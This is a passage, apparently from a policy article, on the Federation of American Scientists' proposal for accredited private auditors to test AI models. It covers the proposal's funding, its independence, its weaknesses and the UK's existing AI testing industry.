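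The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would move much of the testing out of government. AI companies now test their own models or choose who tests them. Under the proposal, companies that opted in would pay fees to fund a pool of private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign them to companies, so an auditor would not have to please a company to win its next contract. The auditors could keep working even if one government testing office lost its director or budget.

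The clearinghouse would still depend on the government, which would oversee it and could lower its standards. A company that expected a bad result could decline to join, unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a strong reason to join. A private auditor might not have access to the classified information that a government institute can use.

The auditors would, however, have a financial reason to defend independent testing, as the insurer State Farm had with airbags. Britain already has the beginnings of such an industry. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AI testing and related services support 12,500 jobs there and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They suggest that the British institute could help set requirements for testing firms, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms. These firms would lobby to keep testing in demand, but they would have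 less reason to fight for strict tests, because the companies they test would be their customers.
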